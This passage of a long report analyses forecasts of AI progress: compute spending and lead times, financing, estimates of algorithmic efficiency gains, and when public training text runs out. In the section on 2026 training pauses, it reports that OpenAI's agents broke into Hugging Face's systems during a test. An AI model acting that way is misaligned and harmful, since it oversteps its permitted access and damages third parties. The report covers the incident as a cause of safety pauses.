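A more detailed model would derive the slowdown from physical limits. Epoch AI tried this with lead times, the delay between planning a project and using it. A very large data centre or power plant takes two or three years, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI thinks developers would need new factories at around $300 billion of compute. It estimates from such figures that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's compute was then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

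The argument also depends on investors being uncertain of the returns. Epoch AI expects them to build a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and only then pay for the next one, so each longer lead time postpones the next decision. Investors who were certain of the returns could order everything at once and wait. Epoch AI admits that lead times might grow by much less than it estimates, and cites xAI's first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build.

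So far, spending has sped up. In testimony, OpenAI's president put the company's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, three times the figure for the year before. Epoch AI now says that a gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. This evidence suggests that a slowdown predicted for sound reasons can still arrive later than expected, and the table above shows how much that matters. It doesn't refute the argument for a slowdown, which concerns much larger projects.

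Plans for single data centres show one sign of slower growth. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 now holds the record with 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Two more doublings by then would bring the record to 6 million. Another site could still overtake Hyperion, and developers can train one model across several sites.

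Electricity limits some projects sooner than money does. OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. If that tripled every year, OpenAI would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States today. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is spreading one expansion over five sites and several developers. Land with permits and a large power connection is scarce, and splitting the expansion lets Anthropic use land that several owners already have.

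The limit on moving data between chips, which GATE leaves out, is also close. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts it at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run with current technology. Training runs growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 would reach that limit in a little over two years, around the end of 2027.

Capital has been easier to find than many people expected. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the programme. Lenders provided $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. The interest rate is 5.75% on the largest part of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part. Google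 gave similar support for the buildings.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But the arrangement works because two profitable suppliers are willing to carry the risk, and they may stop if one large customer fails. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow the difference for some time, but not for twenty years at the present growth rate.

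### Investment as a choice

Companies facing the same chip prices and demand have chosen to spend different amounts on compute. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that his company was spending somewhat less on compute than some rivals. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described investors rewarding Anthropic's restraint and becoming less enthusiastic about OpenAI. It also reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not meet demand.

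Anthropic's restraint did not last. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the usual price. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI now estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

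A model in which companies invest more once AI starts to earn money would have predicted the direction of this change. Davidson's wake-up works roughly that way. Anthropic's statements in February would have been a poor guide to it.

The pauses of 2026 are harder to fit into any of the models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that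 the company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

None of the four models' investment rules would produce a decision to pause training because an AI system attacked somebody. Cotra's spending follows a set path, and Davidson's investors can only speed up their spending. GATE's planner optimizes for consumption, so an attack would give it no reason to stop a profitable training run. The AI Futures Model takes the company's compute as given. A user could imitate a pause by lowering the compute path, but would have to choose when the pause starts and how long it lasts.

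Most of these rules control spending, but the pauses changed how the companies used their compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the same quarter as its pause, presumably because it has to pay for leased chips whether or not they are training anything. A model that treats training compute as a fixed share of a company's total compute would have missed the pauses even with a perfect forecast of spending.

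The pauses have little direct effect on a long projection. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay lowers it by about 6%, and a developer with idle chips may catch up. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a test of GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in mid-November, so newer models were available within two months of OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI may have trained its model before the pause, however.

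Repeated pauses would matter more. If developers lost three months of every year and never caught up, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to 3.3-fold, and after ten years training compute would be 56 times lower than without the pauses. More capable systems can do more damage when something goes wrong, so pauses may become longer or more frequent as AI improves. That would work against Davidson's wake-up, in which better AI always brings in more money. A few months of evidence from two companies is not enough to estimate the strength of this effect, and competition could also push developers to stop pausing.

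## Algorithmic efficiency as a separate trend

Outsiders can estimate a developer's compute from chip orders, leases and electricity use, even when the developer publishes nothing. Better methods leave no such record, so researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Their estimates of how fast efficiency grows range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

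### Compute-equivalent gains

To compare two training methods, a researcher picks a level of performance and measures how much compute each method needs to reach it. The ratio is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 10²² FLOP and the new one 2.5 × 10²¹, the gain is 4. The measure of performance can be a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

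Researchers can measure an efficiency gain directly by training models with and without a new method. More often they compare released models, which usually improved in several ways at once. They then have to decide how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and they attribute the rest to efficiency.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 38 benchmarks, which they combined into a single capability score. They assumed that

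score = *k* ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the contribution of compute and *b* is everything else. They estimated *k* from families of models that Meta trained with one recipe at several sizes, then measured how fast *b* rose among the leading models. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly gain in efficiency |
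|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× |

The published figures are rounded, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the others. The progress to be explained is the same in every row, but extra compute raised scores less in the LLaMA 3.1 family, so an estimate based on that family attributes less of the progress to compute and more to efficiency. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trusted the last row least. They averaged the three values of *k* and got a sixfold gain a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

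Better training data also raises *b*, and so does any compute that the researcher fails to count. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute and leave out the larger model's, so DistilBERT looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) objects to calling this remainder "algorithmic progress" because he thinks most of it comes from data.

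### The first estimates

In the image-recognition study that Cotra relied on, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained 15 published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that this result depends on the performance target Hernandez and Brown chose. The gain would look smaller with an easier target, because early models could have caught up by using a little more compute. Early models might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a harder target, and almost all of the progress would then be attributed to better methods.

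The rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the task. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer could match a 2014 translation program with 61 times less compute. That is an almost fourfold improvement per year, compared with 1.7-fold for images. A forecaster in 2020 who used the translation figure would have started much closer to later estimates for language models. However, that figure is based on only two models.

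In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the threefold rate that many forecasters now use. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss on standard texts was known. They started from a scaling law in which loss falls with more parameters and data, then assumed that each parameter and token became more useful at a constant yearly rate. The best-fitting rate implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

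Extending a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 gives Ho and colleagues' best-known number, a 22,000-fold gain. The ends of the interval would give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold over the same period. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive because no pair of models in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. They add that such a pair would be hard to find, since early researchers had no reason to train their models with enormous amounts of compute.

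They tried about 90 versions of their equation. In some, the scaling law became steeper over time, so that better methods helped large models more than small ones. These versions fitted the data almost as well as the one with a constant yearly gain, so it was unclear from the data whether efficiency had improved equally at every scale.

The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this false assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most compute, a statistical analysis can easily confuse the effects of the two.

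### Why recent estimates disagree

Two later studies returned to retraining models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements on small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025.

| Source | Models or methods compared | Performance measure | Gain per year |
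|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025, retrained at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Easy benchmarks | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023, small models extrapolated to 2023 compute | Loss | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models up to 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Recent models, including post-training | Overall judgement | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |
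| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmarks | 16× or 60× |

Some estimates fall close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the threefold rate alongside a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a threefold estimate based on falling prices. But these figures don't all measure the same thing, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

One large difference between the estimates is whether they include post-training, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The 2024 study leaves it out. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models gained as much on mathematics and science tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. A single tenfold gain multiplies the yearly rate by 3.2 in an estimate that covers two years, but by only 1.2 in one that covers eleven. Reasoning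 models also use more compute to answer each question, and none of these estimates subtracts that extra compute.

MIRI's figures are the highest partly because they cover only catching up with earlier systems. Later developers know that a result is possible and can sometimes distil an existing model. Aaron Scher, who wrote the analysis, took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute up to that point. The slopes ranged from a twofold gain a year to about 30,000-fold, though he measured the steepest over only seven months of 2025. Their weighted average is almost 60-fold a year and their median is 16-fold. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with a fifth of the compute, which works out at 240 million-fold a year.

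A commenter objected that some earlier models, such as Grok 3, had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made them easy to match with less compute. Scher removed two such models and got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The commenter still distrusted the method, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. But the commenter expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall almost 13-fold in a year, and Scher also thought that quite likely.

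At the low end of the compute range, Patel and Han's largest runs used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. They found a 3.7-fold gain from better models between 2019 and 2025 and a 12-fold gain from better data. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain, but switching both the model and the data from their 2019 to their 2025 versions gained only about 15-fold. The gains overlap, so a forecaster who projected them as two sub-trends and multiplied the results would have overestimated six years of progress by a factor of about three. Patel and Han call the effects largely independent because adding them up explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but that doesn't mean the compute savings multiply.

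They also suspect that many improvements help only larger models, which would make their estimate too low for leading developers. Gundlach and colleagues' main finding is that improvements depend on model size in this way.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older version and then retrain the model. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. A newer way of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44, and a better optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave 1.67. The largest gain, 1.87, came from changing how the model keeps its internal numbers in a stable range. Several other changes made almost no difference.

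They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that the transformer would need 21.7 times less compute, but it needed only 7.9 times less. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the Model T. Replacing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each contributed.

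Because a gain of less than tenfold is far below 22,000-fold, the researchers tested whether larger models gained more. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. Undoing the main changes made to transformers since 2017 barely affected how quickly loss fell as compute rose, but switching to an LSTM did affect it. Text is never fully predictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and the table gives loss above an estimated minimum. It sets the transformer's compute in the first row to 1, and the other compute figures are calculated from the fitted curves and the two reported gains.

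| Loss above the minimum | Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.9× |
| 2.5 | 27 | About 780 | 29× |

The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM depends on the amount of compute used. A forecaster who measured the advantage in the first row and applied it to the second would underestimate the compute an LSTM needs by a factor of almost four. If developers moved from the first row to the second by buying more chips, which would take about two years at fivefold compute growth a year, a researcher who compared their models with LSTMs would record a 3.7-fold improvement in algorithms even though the algorithms had not changed.

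The second change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, a scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching using the two formulas, assuming that developers had followed each in turn, though for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

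At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, the extrapolated gains are 352-fold from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else they included. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, smaller improvements they did not test or errors in the extrapolation.

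The growth rate also depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, which they assume gives a constant gain of 2 over an ordinary transformer. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve when measured against ordinary transformers.

The choice of base year affects any forecast that uses effective compute, because it sets the baseline for measuring algorithmic progress. Developers already used transformers in 2020, so a projection that starts from that year, such as Cotra's, should leave out the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, although a rate estimated from models going back to 2012 may include it.

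### How strong the evidence is

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two curves' slopes is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. This range corresponds to 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year, so the total is much less certain than the annual rate. The LSTM might also do better with other settings, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried as hard with LSTMs.

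An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, within a factor of about three of the 2024 estimate. A forum comment, *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data and not algorithms*, called the match "too good" and advised caution. The revised total is half as large, which somewhat supports that caution.

The two studies also give different estimates of the efficiency gain from the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and found almost the same gain at 10²² FLOP as at 10²⁵. But they assumed that switching to a transformer lowers loss by a fixed percentage, so their estimate could hardly grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues let the scaling slope differ between architectures, and their estimate at about 10²² FLOP is roughly fifty times higher. Nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check which estimate is closer.

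Scale dependence also can't explain all the recent estimates of fast progress. Nearly every leading language model released since 2023 is a transformer, so the advantage of transformers over LSTMs doesn't affect comparisons among them. Gundlach and colleagues left out post-training and anything invented after 2023, and relied on other studies for their figures on data. Epoch AI observes that AI improved over the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely cause. Beren sees some evidence that new designs and optimizers have recently begun to contribute more as well.

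Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the paper may have understated its case. The constant gain of 2 for a mixture of experts is probably wrong, because one later study estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it rises with compute. Forethought also thinks the gain from reasoning training depends on scale, since a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward it for solving them, but admits that nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute.

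### Projecting efficiency when compute slows

If part of the gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from growth in compute, a forecaster who projects the two separately counts that part twice, once as compute and once as an efficiency trend that would continue without it. This doesn't distort the forecast while compute keeps growing at its old rate, because the measured rates already reflect the link. But if the forecaster assumes slower compute growth and leaves the efficiency trend unchanged, the forecast will overstate efficiency gains.

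Less than 88% of the gain would disappear if compute stopped growing, because the transformer was already better than the LSTM at the compute available in 2017. That part of its gain required an invention but no further growth in compute. Using the paper's first version, Forethought compared a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 under actual compute growth with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute therefore accounts for about half of the gain.

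Suppose efficiency tripled each year while compute grew fivefold, and half of that gain, on a log scale, depended on the growth in compute. Efficiency would then grow 1.73-fold a year with constant compute, and each 1% increase in compute would raise it by a further 0.34%.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth, projected separately | Efficiency growth, linked to compute | Overestimate of effective compute after ten years |
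|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 3× | None |
| 2.5× | 3× | 2.4× | 11× |
| 1.5× | 3× | 2× | 61× |
| None | 3× | 1.7× | 240× |

The link also makes the date of a slowdown in spending matter more. In the earlier example, one more year of fast spending growth brought a milestone in effective compute forward by 0.8 years. With the link, it brings the milestone forward by almost 1.5 years.

These figures don't assume that researchers run short of compute for experiments. Such a shortage would slow efficiency gains further. Epoch AI knows of no model of AI automating its own research that treats growth in training compute as a source of these gains.

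The share of one half is a guess for any future period, and it could be too high. It comes mostly from a single 2017 invention, and gains from better data may depend much less on scale. Some may even shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from poor text too.

Forethought adds that larger training runs may reveal methods that nobody could have noticed at today's scale, in which case past gains would be a poor guide to future ones. If compute is limited, researchers might never learn how much a method helps at larger scales. It might be 3 times better in a small experiment but 100 times better in a run too large for anyone to carry out.

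Forecasters may also have to wait for evidence of a slowdown in efficiency. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) projects that growth in compute will slow by around 2029 and that AI progress will slow perhaps two or three years later. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year during that lag, a forecaster who still assumed that efficiency tripled every year would overestimate effective compute by a factor of two to three before AI progress visibly slowed.

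## Training data

Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency already include the effect of better data. Larger training runs also need more data. Most training data so far has been text that people wrote for other reasons and put on the internet, and that supply grows slowly. A forecaster who projects fivefold annual growth in training compute has to assume either that this text will not run out or that developers will find something else to train on.

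### How much data a run needs

Training a standard language model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. A developer with 100 times more compute could therefore train a model 100 times larger, use 100 times more data, or choose something in between. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best division by training more than 400 models. They fitted the results with

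loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that remains even for a perfect model. The second term shrinks as the model size *N* grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of data *D* grows. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the loss for a given amount of compute is lowest when *N* and *D* both rise with roughly the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute requires about 10 times the data. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives *D* = √(20*C*/6) for a run of *C* operations. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 41 trillion tokens.

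Under the 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute called for only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference between this law and their own Chinchilla law to a training setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same for runs of every length, which made training on little data look less effective than it was. If compute grows fivefold a year for ten years, Kaplan's law implies about 60 times as much data and the Chinchilla law about 3,100 times as much. A forecaster using Kaplan's law in 2020 could have projected compute correctly and still underestimated data by a factor of about 50.

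The ratio of 20 is less firmly established than the square root. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that a lower ratio is best when the data are better. Developers also exceed the ratio on purpose, which researchers call overtraining, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Raising the ratio fivefold with the same compute takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. How far developers exceed the ratio is a business decision that depends on how much they expect customers to use the model.

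### When public text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public human text developers could use. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page to get about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, was good enough for training, and that repeating it could have the same effect as training on up to five times as much text. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

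Villalobos and colleagues also found that the training sets of language models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2010 (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0), close to the 2.2-fold growth that the Chinchilla law implies when compute grows fivefold. Epoch AI's database gives a faster rate, 3.7-fold a year. But the growth between two of its larger entries, GPT-3 (May 2020, 0.37 trillion tokens) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (April 2025, 36 trillion), is 2.5-fold a year. The database also lists 150 trillion tokens for one OpenAI model released in August 2025, although a smaller model released the same day has 23 trillion. Measuring from GPT-3 to that doubtful entry would raise the rate to 3.2-fold.

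The table starts from Qwen3 and shows when training sets would reach the effective stock.

| Effective stock | Growth of 2.4× a year | Growth of 3.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | Mid-2026 | Early 2026 |
| 300 trillion | Autumn 2027 | Late 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion | Early 2029 | Late 2027 |

Villalobos and colleagues gave a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They expected a training run to use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2028. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level around mid-2028.

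If the amount of text used in training grows 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of public text changes the date it runs out by only 2.6 years. The size of the stock therefore matters a great deal to a forecast for 2028 but very little to one for 2045. Under all of these estimates, public text runs out less than halfway through a twenty-year projection.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

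*Will we run out of ML data?*, an earlier paper by the same team (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), estimated that high-quality text would run out in 2024. Low-quality text would last until 2032 if training sets kept growing at their past rate, or until 2040 if slower growth in compute limited their growth.

The team had assumed that high-quality text was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, and had estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could match or beat curated collections, and that models could learn from the same text several times. The 2024 estimate accounted for both findings. The team separately calculated the effect of overtraining.

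| Assumption | Effect | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text counts as high quality | 5 times more text | 1.8 years later |
| Developers can repeat text | 2–5 times more text | 0.8–1.8 years later |
| Developers overtrain by a factor of 5 | 2.2 times more text needed | 1 year earlier |
| Developers overtrain by a factor of 100 | 10 times more text needed | 3 years earlier |

The first two shifts assume that training sets grow 2.4-fold a year. Together they explain most of the four-year delay, and the full rise in the stock from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would account for 3.9 years. The central date of 2028 leaves out overtraining, so it may be too late. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by a factor of ten.

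By 2025, Meta and Alibaba were using training sets three times larger than the entire stock of usable text estimated in 2022. The estimate failed as a projection because it treated this stock as fixed, when its size depended on how well developers could filter text. It did better as a forecast, since Villalobos and colleagues had called their assumptions unrealistic, named better filtering as a possible solution, and polled their own team, who gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow growth in training compute by 2040.

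More recent estimates have not settled the size of the stock. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of about 10 trillion tokens, which is close to the 2022 estimate and one-thirtieth of the 2024 estimate. The 2024 and 2026 figures are hard to compare because the 2024 figure counts repeated use and a broader range of web pages. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate seems to be its latest, and its work on scaling in 2026 has been mostly about compute. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times more compute than the largest models of 2025. Under the Chinchilla law, a training run 1,000 times the size of Grok 4's would need 1,300 trillion tokens, more than four times the effective stock. Epoch AI thought that finding this much data might be challenging, but that synthetic data, images and video should make it possible.

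### Training with the same text

When new text runs out, developers can train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 in which up to four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as training on new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

Developers can also keep enlarging the model without adding data. In the Chinchilla formula, this shrinks the term *A*/*N*^α but leaves *B*/*D*^β unchanged, so the loss approaches a floor. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the total benefit would equal about two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, or roughly three years at the present rate of compute growth.

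That calculation applies the formula outside the conditions in which Hoffmann's team measured it, which were plentiful text and a single pass through the data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested it on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 million to 400 million tokens. According to the formula, having less text should raise the loss by the same amount at every model size, but in the experiments it hurt larger models more. A projection that keeps using the Chinchilla formula after the text has run out may therefore be too optimistic about the largest models.

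Better training methods would partly offset a shortage of data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it memorized its examples. They then penalized large parameter values up to 30 times more heavily than usual and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that the standard method would need about five times more data to do as well.

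A fivefold gain in data efficiency would postpone the shortage by about 1.9 years. Kim and colleagues expect this gain to persist with larger datasets, although their dataset was 180,000 times smaller than Qwen3's. Researchers would have to find gains of this size every two years to replace growth in data altogether.

### Substitutes for human text

Some substitutes only add to the stock of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social media could delay the shortage by a year and a half, but using them would violate their writers' privacy. Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that all the images and video on the web are equivalent to 1,650 trillion text tokens, too little to prevent a shortage. Bengio and colleagues add that a single frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, so developers will need new ways to train models on video.

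Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could make the supply of training data depend on compute, so a forecaster could no longer project it by counting web pages. Models can already produce enough text. OpenAI's were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But when models learn repeatedly from the output of earlier models, errors can build up and the text becomes less varied, a problem known as model collapse.

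Developers can avoid much of this where a program can check the answers. Villalobos and colleagues give the examples of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned from synthetic geometry problems alone. Bengio and colleagues report that creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses remain much harder, because nobody can check the answers reliably. Researchers are trying to train separate models to check them.

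For general text, recent evidence suggests that synthetic data extend the supply of human-written text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write new text from human documents, and cites earlier findings that the new text has to stay close to its source. If each human document yields, say, five useful versions, the supply is effectively five times larger but still limited.

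Reinforcement-learning environments are simulated tasks, such as a programming project with automatic tests, in which a model acts and receives a score. Genewein and colleagues point out that where a good simulator exists, developers can collect more data just by running it on more or faster chips. They say this kind of training is already a major part of building language models. A projection that includes it needs new assumptions about how developers divide their compute between running simulations and training on text, and about how many kinds of work they can simulate well. Nobody has a long trend for either.

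Developers can also pay experts to write examples, though not in the quantities needed to replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Expert data are more useful for teaching particular skills, but the cost rises with the length of the task. At $100 an hour, 10,000 examples of one-hour tasks would cost $1 million. For tasks that take a month of full-time work, the same number would cost about $170 million, and each example would take at least a month to record.

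*Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that the *AI 2027* forecasters overlooked how few records suitable for training exist of projects lasting months. The scenario's superhuman coder has to work reliably on projects of that length. The objection is weaker if models can learn long tasks by combining skills from short ones or by practising in simulators.

### Leaving data out of a model

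The AI Futures Project assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, which is a reasonable description of the past. A forecaster who extends the measured trend in algorithmic efficiency and then adds a separate trend for data quality would count some of the same progress twice.

But the trend comes from years when developers could also get more text whenever they needed it. As a rough test, suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and text runs out after two years with nothing to replace it. Over about the next three years, larger models then bring the two further orders of magnitude that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. After that, only efficiency keeps rising.

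| Growth needed in effective compute | Years if data keep pace | Years if nothing replaces text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 15 orders of magnitude | 12.8 | 24.3 |

The last column is too optimistic about the first few years, because the benefit of larger models would fade gradually, and probably too pessimistic about later years, because developers would have strong reasons to find substitutes. Even so, it suggests that leaving data out of a forecast makes little difference over the next four or five years but could make a forecast for the 2040s wrong by a decade.

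Eli Lifland thinks data could constrain progress more or less than the model assumes. He guesses that accounting for data would lengthen his forecast "a bit", at least if synthetic data prove hard to rely on fully. A forecaster who gave the last column a 20% chance would add about a year on average to the forecast for a milestone ten orders of magnitude away, so Lifland's guess seems fair for the middle of the range, but the effect on late dates would be much larger. His adjustments for data and unknown errors likewise moved the late end of his range much further than his median. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo sees some recent progress in data efficiency but still considers it one of the two most plausible limitations of present methods.

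The assumption is least plausible after AI starts to speed up research. If algorithms then improve five times faster, the model in effect assumes that data does too. Simulations might keep up, but recordings of month-long projects would not. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* answers that AI researchers could first discover an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, and then collect the data in a few months. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* replies that such accounts overlook many difficulties, and expects these to significantly slow any scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a year. Forethought also expects data to slow the process, so the two disagree mainly about how much. The answer depends on an algorithm that nobody has found yet, and past trends in data are little help in predicting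 when anyone will.

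## Research labour and automated research

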